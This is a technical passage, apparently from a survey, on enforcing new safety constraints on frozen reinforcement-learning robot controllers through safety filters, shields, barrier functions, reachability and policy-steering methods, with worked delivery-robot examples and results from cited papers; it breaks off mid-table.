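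This makes filters suitable for hard constraints. An average limit is harder to filter for, because whether a trip with four close passes is acceptable depends on the other trips. A filter can enforce a cap on each trip if it keeps a count. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) handles such rules in general by attaching a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, to the system. For a cap of two close passes, the states would be 0, 1, 2 and "too many", and the filter would have to keep the robot out of the last one.

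### Computing the safe set

Testing an action is easy once the filter has a safe set. Most of the work goes into finding that set, and four methods are common.

**Safety games.** *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) divides the state space into a grid of small regions and treats control as a game between the controller and an opponent. The controller picks an action, and the opponent picks the next region from those the action could lead to. The computation starts with the set of all regions that contain no violation. It repeatedly removes every region where the opponent can move outside the set whatever action the controller picks. When no more regions can be removed, those that remain form the safe set.

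The hard part is finding which regions each action can lead to. Brorholt and colleagues simulate one step from a few evenly spaced points in each region. For a controller that has to keep a ball bouncing, with 3.6 million regions, this took 19 minutes, compared with 41 hours for a tool that rigorously computes every reachable state. Sampling can miss an outcome, so the guarantee is only statistical. They ran a controller that acted at random under the shield for a million episodes and found no violations.

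**Control barrier functions.** Engineers choose a function *h*(*s*) that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, and the filter limits how fast *h* may shrink:

$$h(s_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1 .$$

For the robot, *h* could be the distance to the closed stretch. With α = 0.05, a robot 10 metres away may cover at most half a metre in the next step. The robot in Zurich averaged 1.68 metres per second, which is 0.168 metres per step at ten decisions a second, so the filter would start to slow it about 3.4 metres before the closure. This *h* works only if the robot can change speed immediately. Otherwise *h* has to include the braking distance, and finding a suitable function for a complicated machine is an open research problem.

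**Predictive filters** look for a safe plan at every step instead of storing a safe set. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes one for a small drone. Fifty times a second, it solves an optimisation problem to look for a sequence of actions covering the next 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. The sequence must start as close as possible to the policy's proposed action, respect every limit, and end in a set of states where a simple backup controller can keep the drone safe. The filter uses an approximate model of the drone, and the plan has to work for every model error within a given bound. The drone carries out only the first action, and the filter then plans again.

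**Reachability.** Let *g*(*s*) be the safety margin in state *s*, which is negative during a violation. The reachability value *V*(*s*) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller does its best and chance does its worst:

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\,g(s),\ \max_a\,\min_{s'}V(s')\Big\},$$

where *s*′ ranges over the states that could follow action *a*. The safe set is then every state with *V*(*s*) ≥ 0, and it is the largest one possible. According to Oh and colleagues, exact solutions are impractical for systems with more than six continuous state variables. For a simulated car with at least 40 sensor readings, they trained a neural network to estimate *V*, which scales better but loses the guarantee.

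An operator without a model can also learn the safe set from experience. In Goodall and Belardinelli's method, a backup policy learns to minimise the chance of ever reaching a violation. The filter allows an action only if the chance of a violation stays below a small threshold when the backup policy takes over afterwards. The thresholds for all the steps must add up to no more than the total risk the operator accepts. A delivery robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 12,000 on a 20-minute trip. If the operator accepts a 1% risk per trip and divides it evenly, the threshold for each action is less than one in a million, which is hard to estimate from data. The method guarantees safety from the start of training only if it has the exact dynamics.

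### What a new constraint changes

A filter depends on the dynamics and on the definition of a violation, but not on the reward, so an operator who changes only the reward can keep the same filter. The amount of work a new constraint requires depends on the method.

| Method | Model it needs | Work after a street closes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety game | A simulator that can start from any state | Solve the game again, using the stored outcomes of each action |
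| Barrier function | Equations of motion or recorded data | Find a new function |
| Predictive filter | An approximate model and a bound on its error | Edit the limit, and check that the plan's final states still satisfy it |
| Reachability | Equations of motion, or a simulator for the learned version | Solve the equation or train the network again |

Like an old policy, an old filter stays safe but becomes needlessly strict if the operator loosens a limit, and it may allow violations if the operator tightens one. A stricter limit can't make an unsafe state safe, so the new safe set lies within the old one, and a safety game can start from the old set and remove regions. If the dynamics change, the model behind all four methods is no longer valid.

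### Adding the filter before or after training

Brorholt and colleagues compared two ways of using the same shield. In pre-shielding, the policy trains with the shield in place and chooses only among safe actions. In post-shielding, the policy trains without the shield, and engineers add it at deployment. An operator who adds a shield to a frozen policy to enforce a new constraint is doing post-shielding.

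The comparison covers five tasks. In the simplest, a random walk, the controller must cross a line in time, choosing between slow steps with a small penalty and fast steps with a larger one. The table lists the other four tasks and the grid used for each comparison.

| Task | What the shield must prevent | Cost to minimise | Regions | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | The ball coming to rest | Number of hits | 3.6 million | 57 minutes |
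| Cruise control | Hitting the car in front | Distance to that car | 1.5 million | 36 minutes |
| Voltage converter | Output more than 0.5 V from 15 V | Voltage error and switching | 7.0 million | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Oil pump | The tank overflowing or running low | Volume of oil held | 1.1 million | 5 hours 23 minutes |

Brorholt and colleagues tried replacing the shield with penalties of up to 1,000 for violations. Larger penalties made the policies safer but didn't guarantee safety. With the shield, they found no violations, and policies trained under it generally performed better on the task than those given it only after training.

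For cruise control, they also tested whether choosing better replacement actions would close the gap. When several actions were safe, the post-shield picked one at random or followed one of three rules.

| Cruise-control policy | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Shield added later, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Shield added later, fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| Shield added later, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
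| Shield added later, policy's own preference | 11,493 | 14.6 |
| Shield in place during training | 6,912 | – |

Adding the shield after training made the cost 65% higher than training under it. The best replacement rule closed only about a seventh of that gap, and it led to more frequent interventions than random choice did. By the time the shield acts, the car may already be in a position where every safe action has a high cost. A policy trained under the shield can avoid reaching that position.

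Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found a smaller difference in their drone experiments. The drone had to fly a figure eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted space, so following the path perfectly would violate the constraint. The highest possible return in simulation was 250.

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 222 | 83% |
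| No filter, penalty for violations | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Filter, small penalty for corrections | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filter, larger penalty for corrections | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |

The differences in the first column are no larger than the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 14 to 17. The gap was clearer on a real drone, where the highest possible return was 375. A policy trained in simulation without a filter or a penalty scored 264 with the filter added, and one trained with the filter scored 316. But a policy trained with only a penalty for violations scored 312. So most of the benefit came from training that included the limit, which doesn't help an operator whose limit was introduced after training.

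The drop to 31 shows the risk of reusing a policy trained under a filter. That policy relied on the filter's corrections and could hardly fly the path without them. An operator who later drops the constraint and removes the filter could have a useless controller. The larger penalty for corrections avoided this on average, but the policy still broke the limits when it flew without the filter.

Training with the filter was also about five times slower per step in simulation, because the drone's computer had to solve an optimisation problem each time. However, the policies trained with filtered actions and safe starting positions passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than standard training.

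Adding a filter afterwards can also leave performance almost unchanged. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, simulated a racing car whose expert controller broke the track limits in 31 of 120 episodes. Their filter checks whether the car could still brake and steer back to the centre line after each action. It removed every violation and raised the average lap time from 5.171 to 5.219 seconds (about 1%). The expert plans with a model instead of using a learned policy, but the filter works the same way with any controller. The expert's driving was presumably already close to the best safe lap, so small corrections were enough.

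### What the optimality theorem covers

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter doesn't have to lower the best performance a policy can reach, provided that the policy trains under the filter, contrary to what engineers have often assumed.

They treat the filter as part of the environment. The policy proposes *a*, the filter turns it into φ(*s*, *a*), and the policy receives the reward and next state that follow from the filtered action. Their theorem has three parts:

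- The system never leaves the safe set during training, whatever the policy proposes.
- A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one.
- If a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together are within ε of the best policy that never breaks the constraint.

The theorem assumes that the filter is perfect, that every training episode starts in the safe set, and that rewards are bounded. It also assumes that the dynamics, the reward and the set of failure states stay fixed.

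The proof of the third part is short. The best value in the filtered environment satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big\{r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\},$$

where *s*′ is the state that follows the filtered action. As *a* ranges over all possible actions, φ(*s*, *a*) ranges over exactly the safe ones. It can't produce an unsafe action, and it can produce every safe action because it leaves those unchanged. So this equation is the same as the one for a controller that chooses only among safe actions. With γ below 1 the equation has a single solution, and the two best values are equal.

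The proof holds only if the filter allows every safe action. If the filter blocks some of them, the maximum is taken over fewer actions, and the policy may do worse than the best safe policy.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a target without hitting four pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a wall. They ran each method with five random seeds.

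Their main filter is rollout-based. Before each action, it simulates that action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and it allows the action if the car comes safely to a stop. They also tried a value-based filter, which uses a neural network's estimate of *V*. They compared both with CPO, which limits expected cost at each update, and with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with no explicit constraint. SAC's episodes ended at the first violation, which gave it some incentive to avoid violations.

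The rollout-based filter allowed no violations on either task in any of the five runs. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than CPO or SAC. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and SAC had the most on Circle. On Goal, the two filtered policies earned about as much reward as SAC, and CPO caught up only after much longer training. On Circle, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned the most reward, even compared with CPO trained to convergence. High rewards there require driving fast near the wall, and the filter kept the car from wasting training time on crashes.

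These results fit the theorem, but the comparison favours the filters in some respects. The count of zero violations covers only the training of the main policy, which lasted 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, and not the 2 million steps used to train the fallback policy. CPO also used a smaller network, with 64 units per layer instead of 256. Some violations are expected from CPO because it is designed to limit average cost. The rollout-based filter made its predictions with a simulator and was also tested in simulation, whereas a filter on a physical car would have to cope with prediction errors.

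### The closed route

The theorem doesn't cover adding a new filter to a policy that was trained without it. In the delivery robot example, the city has closed the last stretch of route A. The frozen policy still chooses A because it was trained when A was open and earned a reward of 10. The filter allows this choice at the fork because driving along the open part of A is safe, and so is waiting at the closure. The robot therefore drives almost to the end, where the filter stops it, so it never delivers anything and its reward is 0.

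A policy that trains under the filter tries A, gets nothing, and learns to take B.

| Controller | Result | Reward | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy, no filter | Drives through the closed stretch | 10 | No |
| Frozen policy with the filter | Stops at the closure | 0 | Yes |
| Policy trained under the filter | Takes B | 7 | Yes |

The filter is perfect in both of the last two rows. In the filtered environment, A is worth 0, B is worth 7 and C is worth 4, so the frozen policy is 7 short of the best return. The theorem guarantees only that its return is no more than 7 below that of the best safe policy, which isn't useful here. Because a dead end isn't dangerous, a stricter filter wouldn't solve the problem either.

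If the city had instead closed A at the fork, the filter would have rejected A there. The robot would then earn 7 if the fallback were B, 4 if it were C, and 0 if it were to wait.

### Better fallback actions

Jin and colleagues tested a similar situation on small grids, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal. The robot had learned a model of the grid and a table giving the value of each action in each cell. They then blocked its usual path with new obstacles. A plain shield, which replaced every unsafe move with a stop, kept the robot from colliding but left it permanently stuck.

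Their own shield checks further ahead, over the next *N* steps of the policy's path. If any point is unsafe, the shield copies the values for the nearby cells and updates the copy in simulation, where the filter corrects any unsafe moves. The robot then picks its next action from the updated copy, and the stored policy never changes.

With *N* = 0 the robot went round in a loop. With *N* = 1 it found a way around the obstacles, and its paths averaged 6% longer than the shortest possible. With *N* = 2 they were 5% longer. Some of the excess came from occasional random moves, which help the robot escape from loops. A robot that retrained on the new grid found the shortest path. It took 0.72 seconds of computing time per step, compared with 1.15 for *N* = 1 and 1.76 for *N* = 2.

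Retraining did worse in a second test, in which a gate on the usual path stayed closed until the third step. The retrained robot took the long way round, and its paths averaged 35% longer than the best possible. The shield with *N* = 1 averaged 6% longer, because it detected when the gate opened. The plain shield did best, since waiting at the gate was the right choice here. If the gate had stayed closed until step 7 or later, going around would have been better, but the plain shield would have kept waiting. So a short closure may not justify retraining, but the operator needs some idea of how long it will last.

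This kind of shield would help the delivery robot only if the operator had kept the value estimates and a model of the streets. It would also need to look much further ahead, because with a short horizon the robot would detect the closure just before reaching it and have to drive all the way back. To choose B at the fork, the shield would have to look ahead along the whole of A, about 12,000 steps for a 20-minute trip at ten decisions a second. Planning with each step as a whole street would be far more practical.

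### How filters go wrong

**Repeated overrides.** At the closure, the frozen policy proposes driving forward ten times a second, and the filter brakes each time. On a moving machine, this can produce rapid switching known as chattering, which wastes energy and wears out parts. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured chattering by how sharply the drone's commands changed. In simulation, a policy trained without the filter or a penalty scored 16.4, and one trained with the filter and a small penalty for corrections scored 7.5. A larger penalty lowered the score to 3.8. They also reduced chattering without retraining, by having the filter stay close to the policy's next two actions instead of just the next one.

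A filter can be over-cautious because its approximate safe set is much too small. When Brorholt and colleagues used a coarse grid of about 190,000 regions for cruise control, their method classified even the starting state as unsafe, so there was no usable shield. A finer grid with 1.5 million regions solved the problem.

A cautious filter loses more reward when obstacles move. Jin and colleagues describe an obstacle that can move one cell per step. After three steps it could be in any of 25 cells, more than half of their grid, and a filter with a hard guarantee has to avoid all of them. Training under an over-cautious filter doesn't recover the lost reward. If the delivery robot's filter wrongly treated B as unsafe, the best policy under that filter would take C and get a reward of 4.

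A filter can also allow unsafe actions if its model is inaccurate. Brorholt and colleagues found an unsafe run with the bouncing ball when they simulated too few points in each region. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' tests on the real drone, the largest gap between the predicted and actual motion was 0.127. They treated the largest errors as outliers and designed the filter for errors of up to 0.052, the average plus three standard deviations. This made the filter less cautious, but its guarantee doesn't apply when an error exceeds that bound.

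If the city closes a street while the robot is driving along it, the robot is already outside the new safe set. Oh and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee avoiding a violation from such a state, and their definition of a perfect filter doesn't specify an action there. A predictive filter doesn't provide one either, because its optimisation has no solution. The operator therefore needs a separate rule, such as leaving the street by the shortest route.

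Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues dealt with this by softening the limits. Their filter may exceed a limit if there is no alternative, but the optimisation penalises this heavily. The filter then always returns an action, but softening the limits led to violations in about 0.2% of training steps in simulation.

Two reasonable limits can also conflict. In Brorholt and colleagues' oil-pump task, the pump must stay off for two seconds after it switches off, and the tank must not run low. A filter that checked each rule separately could switch the pump off and then have to switch it back on immediately. Their shield includes both rules in the same game, so it lets the pump switch off only if the tank has enough oil to last until the pump can restart.

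### Training on safe examples instead

An operator might try to avoid a run-time filter by training the policy on examples that respect the new limit. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ActSafeGuard* on two large pretrained robot models, π<sub>0.5</sub> and Fast-WAM. They trained each model to imitate 300 successful demonstrations of each of four tasks with a simulated two-armed robot. They set each joint's position limits from the most extreme positions in those demonstrations, so the training data contained no violations. Then they counted the steps that stayed within every limit when the models controlled the robot.

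| Task | Steps within limits, π<sub>0.5</sub> | Steps within limits, Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a pot | 84% | 15% |
| Place a shoe | 20% | 6% |
| Hang a mug | 65% | 40% |
| Place an empty cup | 37% | 31% |
| Average | 51.42% | 22.99% |

Adding limits on joint speed lowered the averages to 48.09% and 20.01%. A step counts as a violation if any of 12 joints goes even slightly beyond its limit, so these figures don't mean that the robot was dangerous half the time. Still, the models left the range of their training data on a large share of steps, even though the test tasks were of the same kind as the training tasks.

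Cao and Borrelli found the same problem in racing. With its filter on, their expert never left the track in their tests. Networks trained to imitate this filtered expert, but run without a filter, still broke the limits in 24 of 360 episodes. Networks trained to imitate the unfiltered expert broke them in 55.

Ma and colleagues correct the actions during training as well as at run time. If a change to a planned action would cross a limit, their method shortens the change so that it ends exactly at the limit. Every step then satisfied the constraints. With π<sub>0.5</sub>, the robot completed 80% to 82% of its tasks, compared with 75% to 77% when they corrected the actions only at run time. With Fast-WAM, the figures were 82% to 83% and 76% to 82%. Each task had only 100 trials, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

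The training also has to account for how the correction changes each action. When Ma and colleagues kept the correction in place but blocked the part of the learning signal that passes through it, success at placing a shoe fell from 98% to 3%, while success at placing a cup fell only from 97% to 95%. A controller trained by reinforcement learning under a filter learns the correction's effect from the reward, which depends on the corrected action.

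Cao and Borrelli tried to train a policy that wouldn't need a filter at run time. They alternated between steps that imitate the expert and steps that move the network's actions towards the nearest safe ones. The resulting networks broke the limits in 7 of 720 episodes and averaged 5.139 seconds per lap, slightly faster than the expert. Because some violations remained and their proofs cover only the states seen in training, they recommend keeping a run-time filter as a backup.

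## Steering one frozen policy toward a new objective

An operator can leave every action available to a frozen policy but make the penalised ones less likely, instead of overriding the policy with a safety filter. *Residual Q-Learning* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) calls the general problem policy customisation. The operator has a trained policy but not the reward that produced it, and wants a policy that still does the old job and also scores well on an added reward term. For a new constraint, that term is usually the penalty −λ*c* from Lagrangian training. If the operator can't write the term down, *MEReQ* (2024) infers it from human interventions.

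### Reweighting three routes

Suppose the delivery robot's frozen policy picks routes A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, rather than always taking A as before, and the operator wants fewer close passes. The simplest correction multiplies each route's probability by exp(−cost) and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

| Route | Old probability | exp(−cost) | Product | New probability |
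|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.0183 | 0.0165 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.3679 | 0.0331 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.17 |

The expected cost falls from 3.69 to 1.66, and the expected reward falls from 9.67 to 7.33. This requires only the three probabilities and the three costs, with no training.

A penalty weight λ controls how far the policy moves. The multiplier becomes exp(−λ × cost), and the table above uses λ = 1.

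| λ | A | B | C | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 3.69 | 9.67 |
| 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 2.00 | 7.74 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 1.66 | 7.33 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 5.71 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 4.17 |

With average cost limited to 2, the operator would choose a weight of about 0.86, and the robot would earn 7.74. The best mix of A and B earns 8 at the same cost. The steered policy earns slightly less because it takes C on 13% of trips, even though the limit doesn't require it.

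Reweighting can't add a route that the frozen policy never takes. If C had probability zero, its product would be 0 × 1 = 0 at every weight. Raising λ would push the robot towards B, which has a cost of 1, so an operator who allowed no close passes could never get a suitable policy by steering. The robot in the earlier sections takes A with probability 1, so reweighting wouldn't change its behaviour.

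Very small probabilities cause a similar problem for methods that work from samples. Four draws from the policy in the table would miss C 96% of the time.

### The old reward in the probabilities

A single multiplication is enough for a single choice. But a controller makes thousands of choices in a row, and avoiding a cost now may hurt performance on the old task later. Li and colleagues show that the policy's log-probabilities can replace the old reward when weighing the cost against the old task, provided that the policy is optimal under maximum-entropy RL.

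Maximum-entropy RL maximises the return plus a bonus of τ per unit of entropy, which measures how random the policy's choices are. The optimal policy satisfies

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\tau\big)}{Z(s)},\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tau\log Z(s')\big].$$

*Q* is the value of taking action *a* and acting optimally afterwards, including the later entropy bonuses. *Z*(*s*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms on the left and substituting the expression for *Q* gives

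$$\tau\log\pi(a\mid s)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tau\log Z(s')\big]-\tau\log Z(s).$$

So τ log π equals the old reward plus two terms that depend only on states. Over an episode, these terms cancel except for −τ log *Z* of the starting state, because each step adds the discounted log *Z* of the next state and the following step subtracts it. The controller's actions don't change the remaining term, so maximising the total of τ log π is equivalent to maximising the old return.

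The delivery robot's probabilities fit this formula. With rewards of 10, 7 and 4 and τ = 4/3, the optimal maximum-entropy policy takes A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. An engineer who knew only τ and these probabilities could work out that A's reward is (4/3) × ln(0.90/0.09) ≈ 3.07 higher than B's. The true difference is 3, and rounding the probabilities causes the error.

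To add a new term *r*<sub>new</sub>, the engineer looks for the policy that maximises *w* log π + *r*<sub>new</sub>, where *w* sets how much the old job counts. In theory, any maximum-entropy algorithm could solve this directly. When Li and colleagues tried that on a simulated parking task, a standard algorithm failed to find a solution. Residual Q-learning instead learns only the change in value, *Q*<sub>R</sub>, that the new term brings. With the new policy's entropy weight set to 1, the equations are

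$$Q_R(s,a)=r_{\text{new}}(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')^{w}\exp Q_R(s',a')\Big],\qquad \pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\propto\pi(a\mid s)^{w}\exp Q_R(s,a).$$

The three-route example has no next state, so *Q*<sub>R</sub> is −cost. With *w* = 1, the formula on the right gives the multiplication in the first table.

In a task with many steps, *Q*<sub>R</sub> also includes later penalties. The frozen policy with a filter drove along A until it reached the closed stretch. Under residual Q-learning, a large penalty for entering that stretch would already make the policy less likely to choose A at the fork.

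In the parking task, the new requirement was not to touch the edges of the parking space. The original policy parked successfully in 99.1% of episodes but avoided the edges in only 57.6%. The steered policy parked successfully in 98.7% and avoided the edges in 96.1%. Li and colleagues also trained a policy on the old and new rewards together, but it avoided the edges in only 74.2% of episodes. They attribute such differences mainly to approximation errors in the networks.

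### When log-probabilities mislead

The derivation assumes an optimal maximum-entropy policy, but many deployed policies are not. If the trained policy is deterministic, every action it doesn't choose has a log-probability of minus infinity, so a slightly worse action looks the same as a disastrous one. If the policy's randomness is only leftover exploration noise, its log-probabilities reflect that noise rather than how good each action is.

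A poorly trained policy also causes problems, because its mistakes look like preferences. Li and colleagues also customised a parking policy that had learned by imitation and succeeded in only 70.9% of episodes. Customisation raised its success rate to 83.6%, perhaps because the penalty for touching the edges helped guide the car into the space. But the customised policy avoided the edges in only 66.1% of episodes, compared with 96.1% for the better starting policy.

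The new requirement may also lead the controller into states that the old policy rarely visited. The old policy's log-probabilities in those states may be meaningless, even if it performed perfectly on its own routes. Li and colleagues suggest also including any known parts of the old objective, such as avoiding collisions, in the new term.

### Planning with the frozen policy

The parking controller needed further training to learn *Q*<sub>R</sub>. Li and colleagues avoided this in a highway task by searching through possible futures at run time, but they used an exact simulator and a small set of actions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Residual-MPPI*, extended run-time planning to continuous actions such as steering angles. At each step, their controller does the following:

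1. It runs the frozen policy forward through a model of the dynamics to get a draft plan.
2. It makes hundreds or thousands of copies of the plan with random changes and simulates each one.
3. It scores each copy by its discounted total of *r*<sub>new</sub> + *w* log π, with a correction for the random changes.
4. It averages the changes, giving exponentially more weight to those with higher scores, and adds the average to the draft.
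5. It carries out the first action and starts again.

Wang and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots. The table gives the total of the old and new rewards, averaged over 500 episodes. The "no log π" planner also starts from the frozen policy's draft but scores plans on the new term alone.

| Robot and new requirement | Frozen policy | Planner, no log π | Residual-MPPI | Retrained on both rewards |
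|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah: limit a leg angle | 1,001 | 1,940 | 1,936 | 2,150 |
| Swimmer: limit a joint angle | −245 | −59 | −60 | −4 |
| Hopper: jump higher | 7,253 | 7,367 | 7,363 | 7,825 |
| Ant: also move sideways | 6,334 | 6,104 | 6,847 | 7,409 |

Planning achieved 81% of the improvement from retraining on the half-cheetah, 77% on the swimmer, 48% on the ant and 19% on the hopper. On every robot except the ant, leaving out log π made almost no difference, so staying close to the frozen policy's draft was enough. On the ant, moving sideways competes with moving forwards, and without log π the planner gave up too much forward speed.

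The main test was on GT Sophy 1.0, a racing agent that had beaten the best human players of the driving simulator *Gran Turismo Sport*. GT Sophy often cuts across the grass, which works in the game but would be dangerous on a real track. Wang and colleagues had access only to the agent's policy network. They added a penalty for leaving the course and measured the results over 30 laps.

| Controller | Lap time (seconds) | Steps off course per lap | Laps of data |
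|---|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy, unchanged | 117.77 | 93.1 | – |
| Residual-MPPI | 123.34 | 9.0 | About 2,000 |
| Residual-MPPI, model updated | 122.93 | 4.4 | About 2,100 |
| Residual Q-learning with further training | 130.00 | 0.9 | Over 80,000 |

Planning removed 95% of the off-course steps and made the laps 4.4% slower. The remaining violations were slight touches of the boundary. Further training removed nearly all of them but produced an overcautious controller that still couldn't finish a lap after 2,000 laps. Without log π, the planner couldn't complete a lap either, because a car can avoid leaving the course by standing still.

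The planner also handled a modest change in dynamics. On softer tyres, the unchanged GT Sophy went off course for 131.5 steps per lap, compared with 8.3 for Residual-MPPI, even without an update to its model.

The planner has to replan every tenth of a second. In that time, Wang and colleagues could simulate 500 plans, each covering 15 steps, or 1.5 seconds of driving. That is long enough for a corner, but the planner, like the look-ahead shield, would detect a distant street closure too late. Log π gives the planner some information about what happens after those 1.5 seconds, but only about the old objective. The planner also needs an accurate model, and Wang and colleagues list the move from simulation to real machines as future work.

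### Combining two policies

An operator without a usable model can train a second policy for the new objective, from old logs, and combine it with the frozen one. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, study a product of experts, which multiplies the two policies' probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\propto\pi(a\mid s)^{m}\,\rho(a\mid s)^{1-m}.$$

Here ρ is the second policy, and *m* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the influence of the frozen policy. The three-route calculation is a similar product, with exp(−cost) in place of ρ. An action with zero probability under π again keeps zero probability for any *m* above 0.

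For continuous actions, both policies are bell curves, and the product is a bell curve whose centre lies between the other two. How close it lies to each depends on their precision, which is one divided by the variance. Suppose the frozen policy proposes a speed of 2 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the second policy proposes 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The precisions are 100 and 4. With *m* = 0.5, the combined speed is

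$$\frac{100\times 2+4\times 1}{100+4}\approx 1.96 .$$

So a broad second policy hardly changes the robot's behaviour, while an ordinary average of the two speeds would give 1.5 metres per second. However, if the second policy were as narrow as the first, the product would also give 1.5, whether or not 1 metre per second was a sensible speed.

Hossain and colleagues show that this method gives the same central action as another common method, which follows the second policy while penalising distance from the frozen policy. The two methods differ only in how much their actions vary randomly around that central action, so the choice matters little if the controller always takes it.

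Their main tests used four sets of logs from simulated walking and running robots. For each robot they tried three new objectives with different weights on speed, effort and staying upright, which made 12 combinations. Steering beat the frozen policy in four, roughly tied in five and did worse in three. These counts somewhat overstate how well steering works, because they use the best-performing setting for each combination. The gains were between 55 and 144 points, while the losses were 291, 878 and 2,030. All three losses came with the objective that emphasised speed, which the frozen policies were already good at.

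Hossain and colleagues therefore present the method mainly as protection against a bad second policy. They damaged that policy in three ways and compared the results. The frozen policy alone had an average return of about 1,411.

| Second policy | Used alone | Ordinary average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 200 | 753 | 1,110 |
| With random noise in its weights | 194 | 362 | 640 |
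| Entirely random | 86 | 164 | 1,500 |

The product did best in every row, which the paper calls graceful degradation. But the noisy policy still cut the frozen policy's return by more than half, while the entirely random one did not reduce it. The noisy policy may have kept narrow bell curves around wrong actions, in which case precision gives no protection.

Even slight steering can make a good policy worse. In all nine further combinations whose logs included expert behaviour, steering did worse than leaving the frozen policy alone, even when that policy had 90% of the weight. On one walking task, the frozen policy earned 4,920 and the steered version earned 78 because the robot fell over early. Small changes to every action had evidently upset its balance. When a frozen policy solved none of its maze tasks, every steered version also solved none.

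*Proxy Policy Steering* (2026) uses a related product for large robot models. It trains one small policy to imitate the frozen model and another on demonstrations of the new task, then applies only the difference between them. This should preserve the frozen model's other skills, such as recovering from a failed grasp.

### Setting the penalty weight

The weight needed to meet an operator's cost limit depends on the details of the frozen policy. For example, a second delivery robot might pick A, B and C with probabilities 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001. In ordinary use it would be hard to tell from the first, since both nearly always take A. But with a weight of λ = 1, its expected cost would be 3.38, well over a limit of 2, while the first robot's would be 1.66.

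The units are another difficulty. In the three-route example, a weight of 1 is equivalent to 4/3 units of the original reward, because τ was 4/3. An engineer who doesn't know τ can't make this conversion and has to find a suitable weight by trial and error. Wang and colleagues used values of *w* from 0.0000001 for one simulated robot to 3 for the racing car, partly because the new rewards had different scales.

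Each trial also takes time. At λ = 1, the cost of a single trip has a standard deviation of about 1.5, so the average over 100 trips has a standard error of about 0.15. The operator would therefore need roughly 100 trips to be fairly confident that the average cost of 1.66 is under the limit of 2. The operator could instead adjust λ automatically after each batch of trips, but this would cause the same early violations as Lagrangian training.

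A high weight is a poor way to enforce a hard constraint. Suppose the robot may make no more than two close passes on any trip. A weight of 5 makes A extremely rare, but it also penalises B's single permitted pass, so the robot takes C on 94% of trips and earns 4.17. A filter that removed only A would leave B and C in their old ratio of 9 to 1 and earn 6.7.

### Steering diffusion controllers

That last problem goes away if the penalty applies only to actual violations. Lakshminarayanan, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control*, use such a penalty to steer a diffusion model, which produces a plan by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. If *P*(*Y*) is the frozen model's probability of producing plan *Y*, the steered probability is

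$$P_{\text{new}}(Y)\propto P(Y)\,\exp\big(-\beta\,\Phi(Y)\big),$$

where Φ measures how badly the plan breaks the constraints and is zero if it breaks none. This is the three-route calculation again, applied to whole plans. Permitted plans keep their relative probabilities, and the chance of a violation falls towards zero as β grows. Both results require the frozen model to produce permitted plans with some positive probability.

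The controller also tunes β while it runs. At each step it generates four plans, checks them and updates the weight:

$$\beta\leftarrow\beta+\kappa\,(f-\delta).$$

Here *f* is the fraction of plans that fail the check, δ is the target fraction, and κ sets the speed of adjustment. The rule also keeps β between zero and a maximum. It has the same form as the update for the Lagrange multiplier, but it controls how many candidate plans fail rather than how often the robot violates a constraint. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues set δ to 25%, since the controller normally carries out only plans that pass.

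To produce better plans, the controller adjusts the model's random inputs in the direction that reduces the penalty. If all four plans still fail, it makes up to ten further adjustments, then continues with its previous plan for up to three steps. After that, it carries out the plan with the smallest violation, so it does not guarantee safety.

In the tests, a simulated robot arm had to reach a goal line between six obstacles. The frozen model had learned from 96 human demonstrations covering 24 routes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then added forbidden regions in three layouts and ran 50 episodes in each.

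| Controller | Reached the goal with no violation | Violating steps per episode |
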